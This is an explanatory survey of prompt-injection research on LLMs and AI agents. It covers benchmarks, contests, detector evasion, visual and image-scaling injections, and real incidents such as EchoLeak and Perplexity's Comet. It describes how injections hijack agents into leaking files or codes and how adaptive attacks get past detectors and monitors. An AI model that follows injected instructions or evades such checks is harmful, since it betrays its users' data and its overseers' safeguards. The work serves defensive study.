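Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, put three kinds of detector through a public contest.

The most common kind is a trained classifier. Its developers train a fairly small model on examples of injections and harmless text so that it can tell them apart. The classifier scores each new text, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Microsoft's Prompt Shield works like this, and Microsoft keeps the training data private.

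An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to check whether a text contains an injection. It needs no special training but is slower and more expensive to run than a small classifier.

TaskTracker checks the main model's internal activity rather than the text. It records this activity after the model reads the user's request, and again after it reads the outside text. A simple probe then examines the difference for signs of a new task. In principle, this could catch an injection however it is worded, as long as the injection changes the model's task.

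### AgentDojo

The designers of these defences mostly used their own attacks and test sets, so it was hard to compare their results. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, offered a shared test for agents, and many researchers have since used it. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each test pairs one user task with one attacker goal from the same environment, which gives

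40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

test cases. The benchmark has grown since then, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairs at over 900.

In each case, the agent receives the user's task and chooses which tools to use. Something it reads during the task, such as an email or the bill itself, contains the injection. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and mailboxes to see, for example, whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model to score the results because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the scorer.

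They report the attack success rate as a share of these pairs. They also report the share of user tasks the agent completes when not under attack, and the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task under attack without doing anything harmful.

The best attack tested succeeded in about 48 percent of cases against an agent running on GPT-4o. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92 percent of the time, while attacks never achieved one travel goal that required two unrelated actions. A benchmark's overall rate therefore depends a lot on which goals its designers included.

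Adding a detector from ProtectAI cut the attack success rate to 8 percent, but its false alarms stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. Another defence made the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text, so an agent asked to summarise emails could not send any. This cut the rate to 7.5 percent, but it can't help when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, which was true in 17 percent of cases. Later systems such as CaMeL extended this idea.

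These attacks were generic and not tailored to any of the defences. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that building a defence against any one specific attack is extremely easy, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks.

### New attacks on Claude

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks best. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, its staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in the workspace environment, then tried them on workspace tasks they had set aside.

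AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent. The new attacks also worked well in the other three environments, although the testers had not developed them there. The 11 percent rate mostly reflected how much the model had improved against known attacks.

CAISI also tested repeated attacks. Across five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25 attempts at each attack. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly succeed, so some attacks probably fail nearly every time, however often the attacker repeats them. An attacker who varied the wording between attempts might have done better.

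The five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI pointed out that averaging results across the goals counts them as equally bad. Making the agent download and run a malicious program was one of the more successful attacks and one of the most dangerous.

These tests covered one model with no extra safeguards. They are good evidence that a model can have a low attack rate on a public benchmark and still have a serious weakness, but they don't show whether a detector would have stopped the new attacks.

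### Eight defences, all bypassed

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences that developers can add to a model: a trained classifier, an LLM judge, a filter for improbable text, a warning in the prompt, delimiters, repeating the user's request, paraphrasing the outside text, and fine-tuning the model on attacks that had failed.

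The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and used gradient searches to find text that made the injection more effective. Against the classifier and the judge, the search looked for text that would both make the agent follow the injection and make the detector classify it as harmless. Carlini and Wagner used much the same method to bypass detectors of adversarial images in 2017.

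Zhan and colleagues ran 100 cases from the earlier InjecAgent benchmark on two agents, one using Vicuna-7B and the other Llama3-8B. Plain injections succeeded 56 percent of the time against the Vicuna agent with no defence, and 12 percent with fine-tuning as the defence. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than half the time against every defence tested, on both agents.

The detectors almost stopped working once attackers adapted. The classifier, also from ProtectAI, caught 61 percent of the plain injections and at most 10 percent of the adapted ones. The filter for improbable text caught 65 percent of attacks containing the gibberish that ordinary gradient searches tend to produce. When Zhan and colleagues switched to a search that produces more readable text, the filter caught about 1 percent.

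On the Llama agent, plain injections succeeded 9 percent of the time with no defence, while the adapted attacks succeeded far more often against the defences. The plain injections had not been optimised, so the difference doesn't show that the defences made the agent more vulnerable.

Zhan and colleagues tested each defence alone, using two small models and an attacker with full knowledge of the system. They didn't measure how the defences affected ordinary use. Their results show that all eight defences can fail badly, but not how often an outsider would beat a commercial product that combined several of them.

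### LLMail-Inject

Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest came closer to that situation. Microsoft and its partners built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to hijack it. Contestants sent the assistant an email to try to make it send a set message to a set address when its user asked for something routine, such as a summary of recent mail. In the most complicated version, the message also had to include a confidential figure from somebody else's email.

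The assistant ran on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained with the instruction hierarchy, or Phi-3, an open model from Microsoft. Its defence was spotlighting, Prompt Shield, an LLM judge, TaskTracker, or all four together. The first round had 40 challenges, one for each combination of four scenarios, two models and five defence setups.

Contestants knew how the defences worked and learned after each entry which steps had succeeded. They couldn't see the assistant's replies, its system prompt or the exact markers that spotlighting used. A determined outsider would perhaps face similar conditions, although a real product would rarely give such helpful feedback.

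Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people submitted 461,640 entries in two rounds. In the first round, fewer than 1 percent of entries (about 3,000) succeeded in making the assistant send the right message without setting off a detector. Another 21,400 would have worked if a detector hadn't caught them. Evading the detectors seemed to make attacks weaker. The assistant tried to send an email in response to about 19 percent of the entries that the detectors caught, but only 4 percent of those they missed.

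A success rate below 1 percent can be misleading, because most entries were failed drafts from people who kept trying. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually succeeded. The table gives this share for the scenario with the confidential figure, using GPT-4o mini. It also gives the average number of entries that successful teams made before their first success, across all scenarios and both models.

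| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average entries before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60 percent | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53 percent | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44 percent | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32 percent | 506 |
| All four together | 17 percent | not reported |

One team in six got past even the best arrangement, but the differences between the defences still matter, since an attacker who needs 500 attempts is more likely to be noticed or to give up than one who needs 90. These averages are rough because the number of attempts varied greatly between teams.

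Combining defences worked better here than it had for image classifiers. In the second round, which used stronger versions of the defences, nobody beat all of them together on GPT-4o mini. The organisers had made many changes at once, including adding a filter that blocked close copies of first-round attacks, so it is impossible to tell which change helped most. The second round also had far fewer contestants, and they had only five weeks.

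Many of the winning emails read like ordinary office messages. Real work emails are full of instructions, so a classifier that looks for suspicious wording has little evidence to distinguish the attacks from them. When the organisers later reran the detectors on first-round entries that had made the assistant try to send an email, two versions of Prompt Shield caught 60 and 68 percent, and the LLM judge caught 99.4 percent.

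The organisers also replayed contest attacks against models that hadn't taken part. One was Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter open model that some of SecAlign's designers had trained with an improved version of their method. Attacks on it had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on earlier benchmarks, but contest attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time. Against GPT-5, attacks had succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time on earlier benchmarks for agents, compared with about 23 percent for contest attacks. Nobody had adapted the contest attacks to either model, so an attacker who did could probably succeed more often.

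### Defences built for text

None of these tests included an image, and some of the defences would be hard to apply to one. Datamarking puts markers between words, which software can't easily do to writing in a photograph. StruQ's front end deletes forged separators from text, but a picture of a separator contains no characters to delete.

Training could carry over to images more easily. Wallace and colleagues hoped to extend their method to images, as did SecAlign's designers, who expected images to be harder to defend than text because attackers can search over pixel values much more easily than over words.

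Wallace and colleagues also wrote a system prompt that spelled out the hierarchy, to compare with their training. This prompt ranked instructions in images or audio below the user's messages but above text from web pages and other tools. An agent that followed this ranking while browsing would give an attacker's instruction more authority in an image on the page than in the page's text.

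## 2024 to 2025: AI agents that read screens, and product fixes that were bypassed

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. The user gives it a task, and software sends the model a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. The software carries out the action and sends a new screenshot, repeating the process until the model indicates that the task is finished.

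An agent that works from the screen alone is called a computer-use agent. A browser-use agent works inside a web browser and also receives the page's underlying text, often with a numbered list of the buttons and links it can click.

Both kinds take in whatever the screen shows, including things the user never asked about. Anthropic says browsing is especially risky because every page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry an injection, and because a browser agent can take many actions that an attacker could exploit. When Goodside's off-white text hijacked ChatGPT in 2023, the user got an unwanted remark about a shop. An agent hijacked in the same way might download a file or send an email, perhaps while nobody is watching.

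### Pop-ups that agents clicked

Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, tested whether agents would click on pop-ups that an experienced person would ignore. They used 50 easy tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and 72 from VisualWebArena, which uses copies of websites. The agents ran on GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including the October release. Software drew a pop-up whenever the screen had room for one. Clicking on it had no effect, and the agent then carried on.

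On average, the agents clicked on the pop-up in 86 percent of the steps in which one appeared. Every model clicked at least 80 percent of the time on the OSWorld tasks and at least 62 percent of the time on the web tasks. When the researchers left the pop-ups blank, the agents they retested clicked on them less than 4 percent of the time, so the agents were responding to the words and not just to the presence of a pop-up.

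The pop-ups in this test referred to the user's request, which a real advertiser would rarely know. When the researchers replaced this with a generic false alarm, GPT-4 Turbo working from screenshots alone still clicked in 90 percent of steps, but GPT-4o clicked in only 1 percent on the web tasks. When another model guessed the request from what was on the screen, the rates were 54 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 8 percent for GPT-4o. The 86 percent figure is therefore close to a worst case for some agents, but others would do almost as badly against an attacker who didn't know the user's request.

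Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. GPT-4 Turbo clicked on them in 93 percent of steps without this warning and 96 percent with it. A more specific warning, against obeying on-screen instructions to click, cut the rate to 52 percent. But it barely helped GPT-4o on the web tasks, and it could also make an agent ignore useful instructions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the agents couldn't tell pop-ups from the rest of the screen, which would make a warning about pop-ups of little use.

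Repeating the warning at every step worked better, but GPT-4 Turbo still clicked on a pop-up at least once in 32 percent of tasks. This rose to 44 percent after the researchers slightly reworded the pop-ups in response. The agent then clicked in only 10 percent of individual steps, but the share of tasks is the figure that matters if one click is enough to install malware.

The agents wrote out their reasoning before each action, and in most successful attacks they mentioned the spot that the pop-up instructed them to click. In some, though, the agent described a sensible next step in the user's task and then followed the pop-up's instruction instead. A monitor that reads only an agent's reasoning would miss these cases.

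### From a click to a stolen file

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could achieve a goal through an agent, rather than just distract it into clicking on a pop-up. They built copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, and wrote 306 test cases in which the agent encountered a visible instruction in a pop-up, chat message or email. Most of these instructions involved the user's own computer, such as finding a private file and sending it to the attacker. A person would easily have spotted them, but Cao and colleagues assumed that the user had handed over the task and wasn't watching.

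They recorded how often each agent attempted the attacker's task and how often it completed it. Three language models judged each run by majority vote, which matched human judgements 98 percent of the time for attempts and 95 percent for completions. The table gives the completion rates of four of the eight agents.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC News | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
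| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

Among the computer-use agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was easier to hijack through pop-ups than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It recognised the attack in 17 percent of the Booking.com cases, compared with 64 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models did badly on Messenger and email, perhaps because messages normally contain requests.

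How often the agent attempted the attacker's task depended heavily on what the user had asked it to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97 percent of email cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17 percent when the user had asked for a summary. Sending a message is a normal part of replying to emails but not of summarising them. A benchmark made up mostly of summary tasks could therefore make a vulnerable agent look safe.

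Anthropic's computer-use system had an extra layer of protection that the browser-use agents lacked. Anthropic hasn't published the layer's design. Cao and colleagues credit it, along with Anthropic's training, for the lower attack success rates in the computer-use tests. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran in both systems, so its training can't explain the gap between them. The two kinds of agent also faced different test cases, which makes the layer's effect hard to isolate, and the protected agent did worse on Messenger. The layer probably helped against pop-ups, but more than a third of the Booking.com attacks still succeeded.

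Cao and colleagues also tried adding a warning to the system prompt, which lowered the success rate for some combinations of agent and platform and raised it for others.

All these attacks were set in advance rather than adapted to the defences. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) later adapted their attacks to the defences and succeeded about 92 percent of the time.

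### Agents that started the attacker's task but couldn't finish it

Some researchers thought that tests like these gave the attacker too much control. For example, a criminal who controls an online shop's payment form can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to what an ordinary user of a website can do. It used copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker could write posts and comments but couldn't create pop-ups or change what other people had written.

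The benchmark has 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on their account. Evtimov and colleagues combined each goal with two easy user tasks and two styles of injection, for 84 tests (21 × 2 × 2). A language model judged whether the agent had started to pursue the attacker's goal, and ordinary code checked whether the agent had achieved it. The table shows some of the results as percentages of the 84 tests.

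| Model | What the agent saw | Defence | Started | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Page text | None added | 32.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | Page text and screenshot | None added | 42.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | Page text and screenshot | Warning in prompt | 22.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | None added | 58.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Screenshot | Warning in prompt | 50.0 | 3.6 |
| o1 | Page text | Instruction hierarchy | 85.7 | 16.7 |

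Each test is 1.2 percent of the total, so small differences in the last column mean little, but the gap between the last two columns is much too large to be chance. The researchers went through some of GPT-4o's runs by hand to see what happened. In nearly half of them, the agent's first action after reading the injection served the attacker, but the agent then often went back to the user's task or got lost and clicked on something irrelevant.

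Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". The agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only 2 percent of a harder set of ordinary tasks on the same sites, so its failure to complete attacks is weak evidence that it can resist them. OpenAI's o1 did best on the ordinary tasks, at 21 percent, and also completed the most attacks.

This kind of protection disappears as agents improve, and they have improved greatly since. In VPI-Bench, where many of the attacker's tasks were simpler, agents often completed the attacks they attempted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 46 percent of the email attacks and completed 45 percent. A low completion rate is good evidence for a defence only if the agent could have completed a similar task for its user.

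The o1 results also cast doubt on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. Every injection reached o1 through a tool, the lowest-ranked source, yet the model started on the attacker's goal in 86 percent of tests. Moving the description of the agent's abilities from the system message to a lower-ranking developer message reduced this to 58 percent. Nobody knows why, since neither message contained the user's request or the attack.

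Evtimov and colleagues could run this test only with text, because the OpenAI interface they used didn't accept images in tool messages, which rank lowest in the hierarchy. A developer who built a screenshot agent on that interface would have had to put the screenshots in a higher-ranked type of message, even though the hierarchy depends on the software correctly labelling the source of each input.

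### Hidden text in medical images

An injected image can do serious harm when somebody relies on the model's answer, even if the model takes no action. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four models to describe pictures of 18 confirmed cancers, ranging from CT scans to photographs of skin. They then added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the typed prompt, in the picture itself, or in another picture shown just before it. In the pictures, the instruction was sometimes large and clear, and sometimes too faint or small for a person to notice easily.

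Over 594 attacks, all four models missed many more cancers:

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 percent | 70 percent |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 percent | 57 percent |
| GPT-4o | 22 percent | 89 percent |
| Reka Core | 41 percent | 92 percent |

Faint and tiny writing misled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as well as large writing did, but it was less effective against the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33 percent of the cancers when the writing was faint and 58 percent when it was clear. A doctor who checked the picture for tampering might therefore miss writing that could still mislead the model.

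Clusmann and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by instructing the models to behave ethically, by having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and by combining the two. They explicitly told the second copy to search the picture for malicious content. None of these defences worked for three of the models, but the ethical instruction cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65 to 28 percent. A second copy of a model is a poor safeguard if the same picture can fool both copies, as Carlini and Wagner had found with image classifiers in 2017.

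The study is small, and an attacker would need to alter a patient's images or the prompt before they reached the model, which is harder than posting a comment on a website. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17 and 41 percent of obvious cancers, so they weren't ready for this job. But better models haven't solved the problem. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving two of the same researchers, tested models on surgical videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model tested, answered 80 percent of questions correctly, but only 50 percent when false text stayed on screen throughout the clip.

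When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step about whether a patient was bleeding, the false text also corrupted the models' visual descriptions, such as how the blood was flowing. A doctor who checked the answer against the reasoning could therefore find that they agreed, even though both were wrong.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and follow the instructions. Its answer then made the employee's software load an image, which sent some of that material to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

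Microsoft had several protections in place, but the attack bypassed them all in ways their designers had not anticipated. A detector meant to catch injections missed the email because it read like an ordinary message to the employee. Microsoft also removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers and restricted where images could come from, but Aim Security found gaps in both measures.

Aim Security had found the flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. The injection was text, and the image was used only to send data out. The case still matters for multimodal products because software often loads images automatically, on the assumption that this is harmless.

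### When the user and the model see different images

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, shows that a picture can look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions once an AI system shrinks it for the model. People who check the full-size picture before giving it to the system may therefore not see what the model receives.

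Trail of Bits used such pictures to extract user data from systems including Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets people use Gemini by typing commands. The attack also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. According to SecurityWeek, victims sometimes don't see the shrunken picture, particularly when they use a command-line program.

Google disputed that this was a vulnerability in Gemini CLI. It told The Register, a technology news site, that the attack required the user to override a default setting and declare that they trusted the input, and said it would add a clearer warning for people who did so. This is a reasonable point about how likely the theft was, since the default setting would have given the user a chance to stop it, but the model still received a different picture from the one the user saw.

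According to CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data*, the company advises limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model will see, and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. Limiting upload size removes this particular mismatch. A preview helps only if the user looks at it carefully, which seems unlikely when an agent processes hundreds of screenshots. Confirmation also helps against other injections, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the hidden text.

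A detector that inspects the original upload can miss writing that appears only in the smaller version, so it needs to inspect the image after all processing.

### Instructions without words

A detector that inspects the right image may still miss an instruction if it looks only for text. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes instructions made from a row of simple pictures that together stand for a command, as in a picture puzzle. Software that transcribes writing finds no words in them.

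The testers got models to turn such puzzles into short programs and into commands that read or delete a file. They attribute this partly to models processing text and images together from the start, which can give a picture of a thing and the word for it similar internal representations. Developers also train models to solve visual puzzles, and this attack depends on that ability.

NVIDIA's demonstrations show that a model can work out a command from pictures, so a defence can't rely on detecting words. Getting an agent to interrupt a user's task to obey such a command on a web page is much harder, and the demonstrations don't show how often that would happen. NVIDIA published no success rates. It recommends focusing on the model's output, for instance by checking the model's commands before they run and asking the user to confirm sensitive ones.

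### Perplexity's Comet browser

The best-documented dispute over a fix concerns Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can read web pages and act on them. Brave, which makes a rival browser, examined Comet while developing its own agent. Brave had a commercial interest in finding faults, but it published dates and a demonstration of the attack.

Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked Comet to summarise a page, it gave the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, and a hidden comment on the page made the assistant collect the user's email address and a one-time login code from their inbox and post both on Reddit. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

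Browsers' long-standing same-origin policy stops code on one website from reading a user's data on another. It did not prevent this because the website only supplied text to the assistant, which visited each site with the user's logins.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and introduced a fix on July 27, but Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. Brave tested again on August 13 and concluded that Perplexity appeared to have fixed the flaw, so Brave published the details on August 20. Later tests showed that Comet was still not fully protected against this kind of attack. Brave reported the problem again and added a note to its post.

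Perplexity said it had fixed the flaw, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Brave's note doesn't explain how its later tests differed, so outsiders can't tell how serious the remaining problem was. But Brave's experts had briefly believed the fix worked. Repeating an attack after a fix shows only whether that attack still works, and a slightly different one may get through.

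In October Brave found that Comet could be attacked through images. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib report in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that the assistant read text in the screenshot that was too faint for a user to notice and treated it as a command. A filter on the page's text would have missed the attack. The researchers think Comet may have used transcription software to extract the text, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public.

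This shows that the same kind of instruction could reach the same assistant by another route, though it doesn't prove that Perplexity's earlier fix had failed on the problem it was meant to solve. Fixing one route can give users false confidence if others are still open.

Chaikin and Sahib also tested Fellou, another browser with an AI agent. It showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. Asking Fellou to go to a page was enough to send the page's content to the model, so the user didn't have to request a summary. Fellou's designers may have assumed that visible text is safe because the user can see it, but the user hasn't had time to read a page the agent has just opened.

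Brave told Fellou about its flaw on August 20 and Perplexity about the screenshot flaw on October 1, and published both on October 21. Its post doesn't mention a fix or a reply from either company, and Willison noted the same day that it was unclear whether they had dealt with the problems. Trail of Bits audited Comet's assistant and identified four injection techniques that could have exposed a user's private Gmail data. Perplexity published an account of its defences on October 22 and, according to PPC Land, described prompt injection in it as an unsolved problem.

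## October 2025: twelve published defences retested

Brave's tests of Comet covered one company's fixes. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported retesting twelve published defences. They adapted their attacks to each defence and bypassed all twelve. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. The fourteen authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

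Nasr and colleagues asked how researchers should test defences for language models. The usual tests used either a fixed list of attacks or an automated search that wasn't designed for the defence being tested, and they thought both were far too weak. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had also worked on the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues that got past thirteen image-classifier defences.

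### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of access: to the model's internal parameters, only to the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, or only to the finished text. They also assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power. This is a sensible way to test whether a defence can fail, but the results can't show what an attack would cost a criminal.

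The researchers used four kinds of attack, in all of which the attacker tries something, checks how well it worked, and revises it. They used gradient attacks, which are unreliable on text, against only one defence. In the reinforcement learning attacks, a language model practised writing injections and was rewarded for getting closer to the goal. It could also read each paper's explanation of how its defence worked. In the search attacks, a language model proposed new versions of its most promising earlier attempts, up to 800 attempts in all. For the human attacks, more than 500 people joined an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

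### Warnings and repeated requests

Nasr and colleagues sorted the defences into four groups: prompting, training, detectors, and defences that depend on something the attacker doesn't know.

The prompting group included spotlighting, which marks outside text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text. In earlier tests, fixed attacks had succeeded against these defences as little as 1 percent of the time. The search attack succeeded in at least 95 percent of scenarios on three of the four models tested.

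The researchers ran these tests on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, leaving out its banking tasks, which they considered less realistic. The table gives some of the results for this group and for the detectors and MELON, which are covered later. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, and the last shows the percentage of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

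| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
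| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The increase from the first column to the second is a little misleading, because the fixed attack got one try per scenario while the search attack got up to 800. Some of the increase therefore comes from the extra tries. But the search seldom needed many. Against Gemini with spotlighting, half of its successes came within 14 tries, compared with 13 without a defence.

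Comparing defended and undefended models under the same attack is more informative. Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate on Gemini only from 100 to 99 percent.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the model wasn't vulnerable. But the search attack succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios with no defence and 47 percent with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences are no more robust than an undefended model, but here spotlighting seems to have helped. The difference might be partly luck, since they warn that results vary a lot between runs of the search. They also believe that an attacker with a larger budget could reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

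The third prompting defence, RPO, adds specially optimised text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. It also failed.

### Training on prepared attacks

Meta SecAlign is an open model trained with an improved version of SecAlign. Its designers had reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded in 96 percent of scenarios. The attack succeeded in every scenario against the ordinary Llama model on which Meta SecAlign is based.

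The training did slow attackers down. The median successful search took 37 attempts against Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 against the ordinary model. The training also works well against familiar attacks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that attacks built from standard templates had success rates at or near 0 percent. A developer who saw only that result would probably think the problem was almost solved.

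StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in a separate data field, failed in every case the researchers tried. So did Circuit Breakers, a training method meant to stop jailbreaks.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of these defences to their training examples. The developers prepared their attacks in advance, or used weak ones, and hoped that the model would learn to resist others. Image-classifier researchers had already found that training on attacks helped only when the training process kept generating new ones against the network.

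### Detectors

The four detectors were Protect AI's, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard. Three are small trained classifiers, and Model Armor's design isn't public. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model, the search attack succeeded in 71 percent of scenarios against PIGuard and 90 to 94 percent against the other three.

PIGuard had a lower rate, but an agent protected by it completed only 39 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 74 percent for an agent with no defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their limited robustness if developers adjusted them to give an acceptable number of false alarms.

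Participants in the new contest got 123 injections past detectors even in the strictest setting. Many of the contest's successful injections looked like routine office notes, as in the LLMail-Inject contest.

The search attacker received the detector's verdict and level of confidence after each attempt, a large advantage over most outsiders. These results are therefore closer to a worst case than to what a stranger attacking a commercial product could expect. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to add and stop some careless attackers.

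### Data Sentinel

The last group contains the two most inventive defences. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses a model's weakness to prompt injection to flag attacks.

The software picks a random string, the secret key. It gives a separate model an instruction to repeat the key and ignore whatever follows, and then adds the outside text that it wants to check. If the text is harmless, the model should repeat the key. If it contains an injected instruction, the model will probably follow that instead and fail to repeat the key. Let g be the detecting model, s the instruction to repeat the key k, and x the outside text. The software flags x when

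k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where ‖ means that one text follows another.

An ordinary model sometimes resists the injection and repeats the key anyway, so the detector misses the attack. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detecting model to be more gullible. They set this up as a contest between the detector and a simulated attacker. Leaving out the averages over many examples, training looks for a detecting model that solves

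min<sub>g</sub> { max<sub>x′</sub> [ −ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x′)) − αℓ(y, f(t ‖ x′)) ] + βℓ(k, g(s ‖ x)) }

Here x′ is text that contains an injection, f is the main model, t is the user's task and y is the attacker's target output. The function ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the given string, and α and β set the balance between the goals. The simulated attacker tries to make the detecting model repeat the key and the main model produce y. Training then changes the detecting model so that it fails to repeat the key when it reads x′ but still repeats it when it reads the harmless text x.

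Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 35,700 injected texts, using tasks such as spam detection and summarising. It missed at most 7 percent of any kind of attack and raised almost no false alarms. They also designed three adaptive attacks, and the detector missed at most 6 percent of these, with one exception that they reported themselves. When the user's task and the attacker's were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative, it missed 87 percent of the attacks from an automated search. In that case, the attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction, because misleading data is enough.

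*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) described a more basic weakness in July 2025, three months before the retest. The design depends on an injected instruction having the same effect whatever else is in the prompt. But the detecting model reads the injection, the instruction and the key together, and its response to one can depend on the others. The attacker does not know the key, but it is in the model's prompt, so an injection can tell the model to behave normally during the check. Making the model more likely to follow injections then helps the attacker. In the paper's tests, detection fell to as little as 1.5 percent, while the injected task succeeded up to 88 percent of the time. The attack needed neither access to the model's parameters nor an automated search.

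Liu and colleagues had tried two handwritten attacks with much the same aim, and their detector had caught every attempt. They attacked in the right place but concluded too soon that the detector was safe there.

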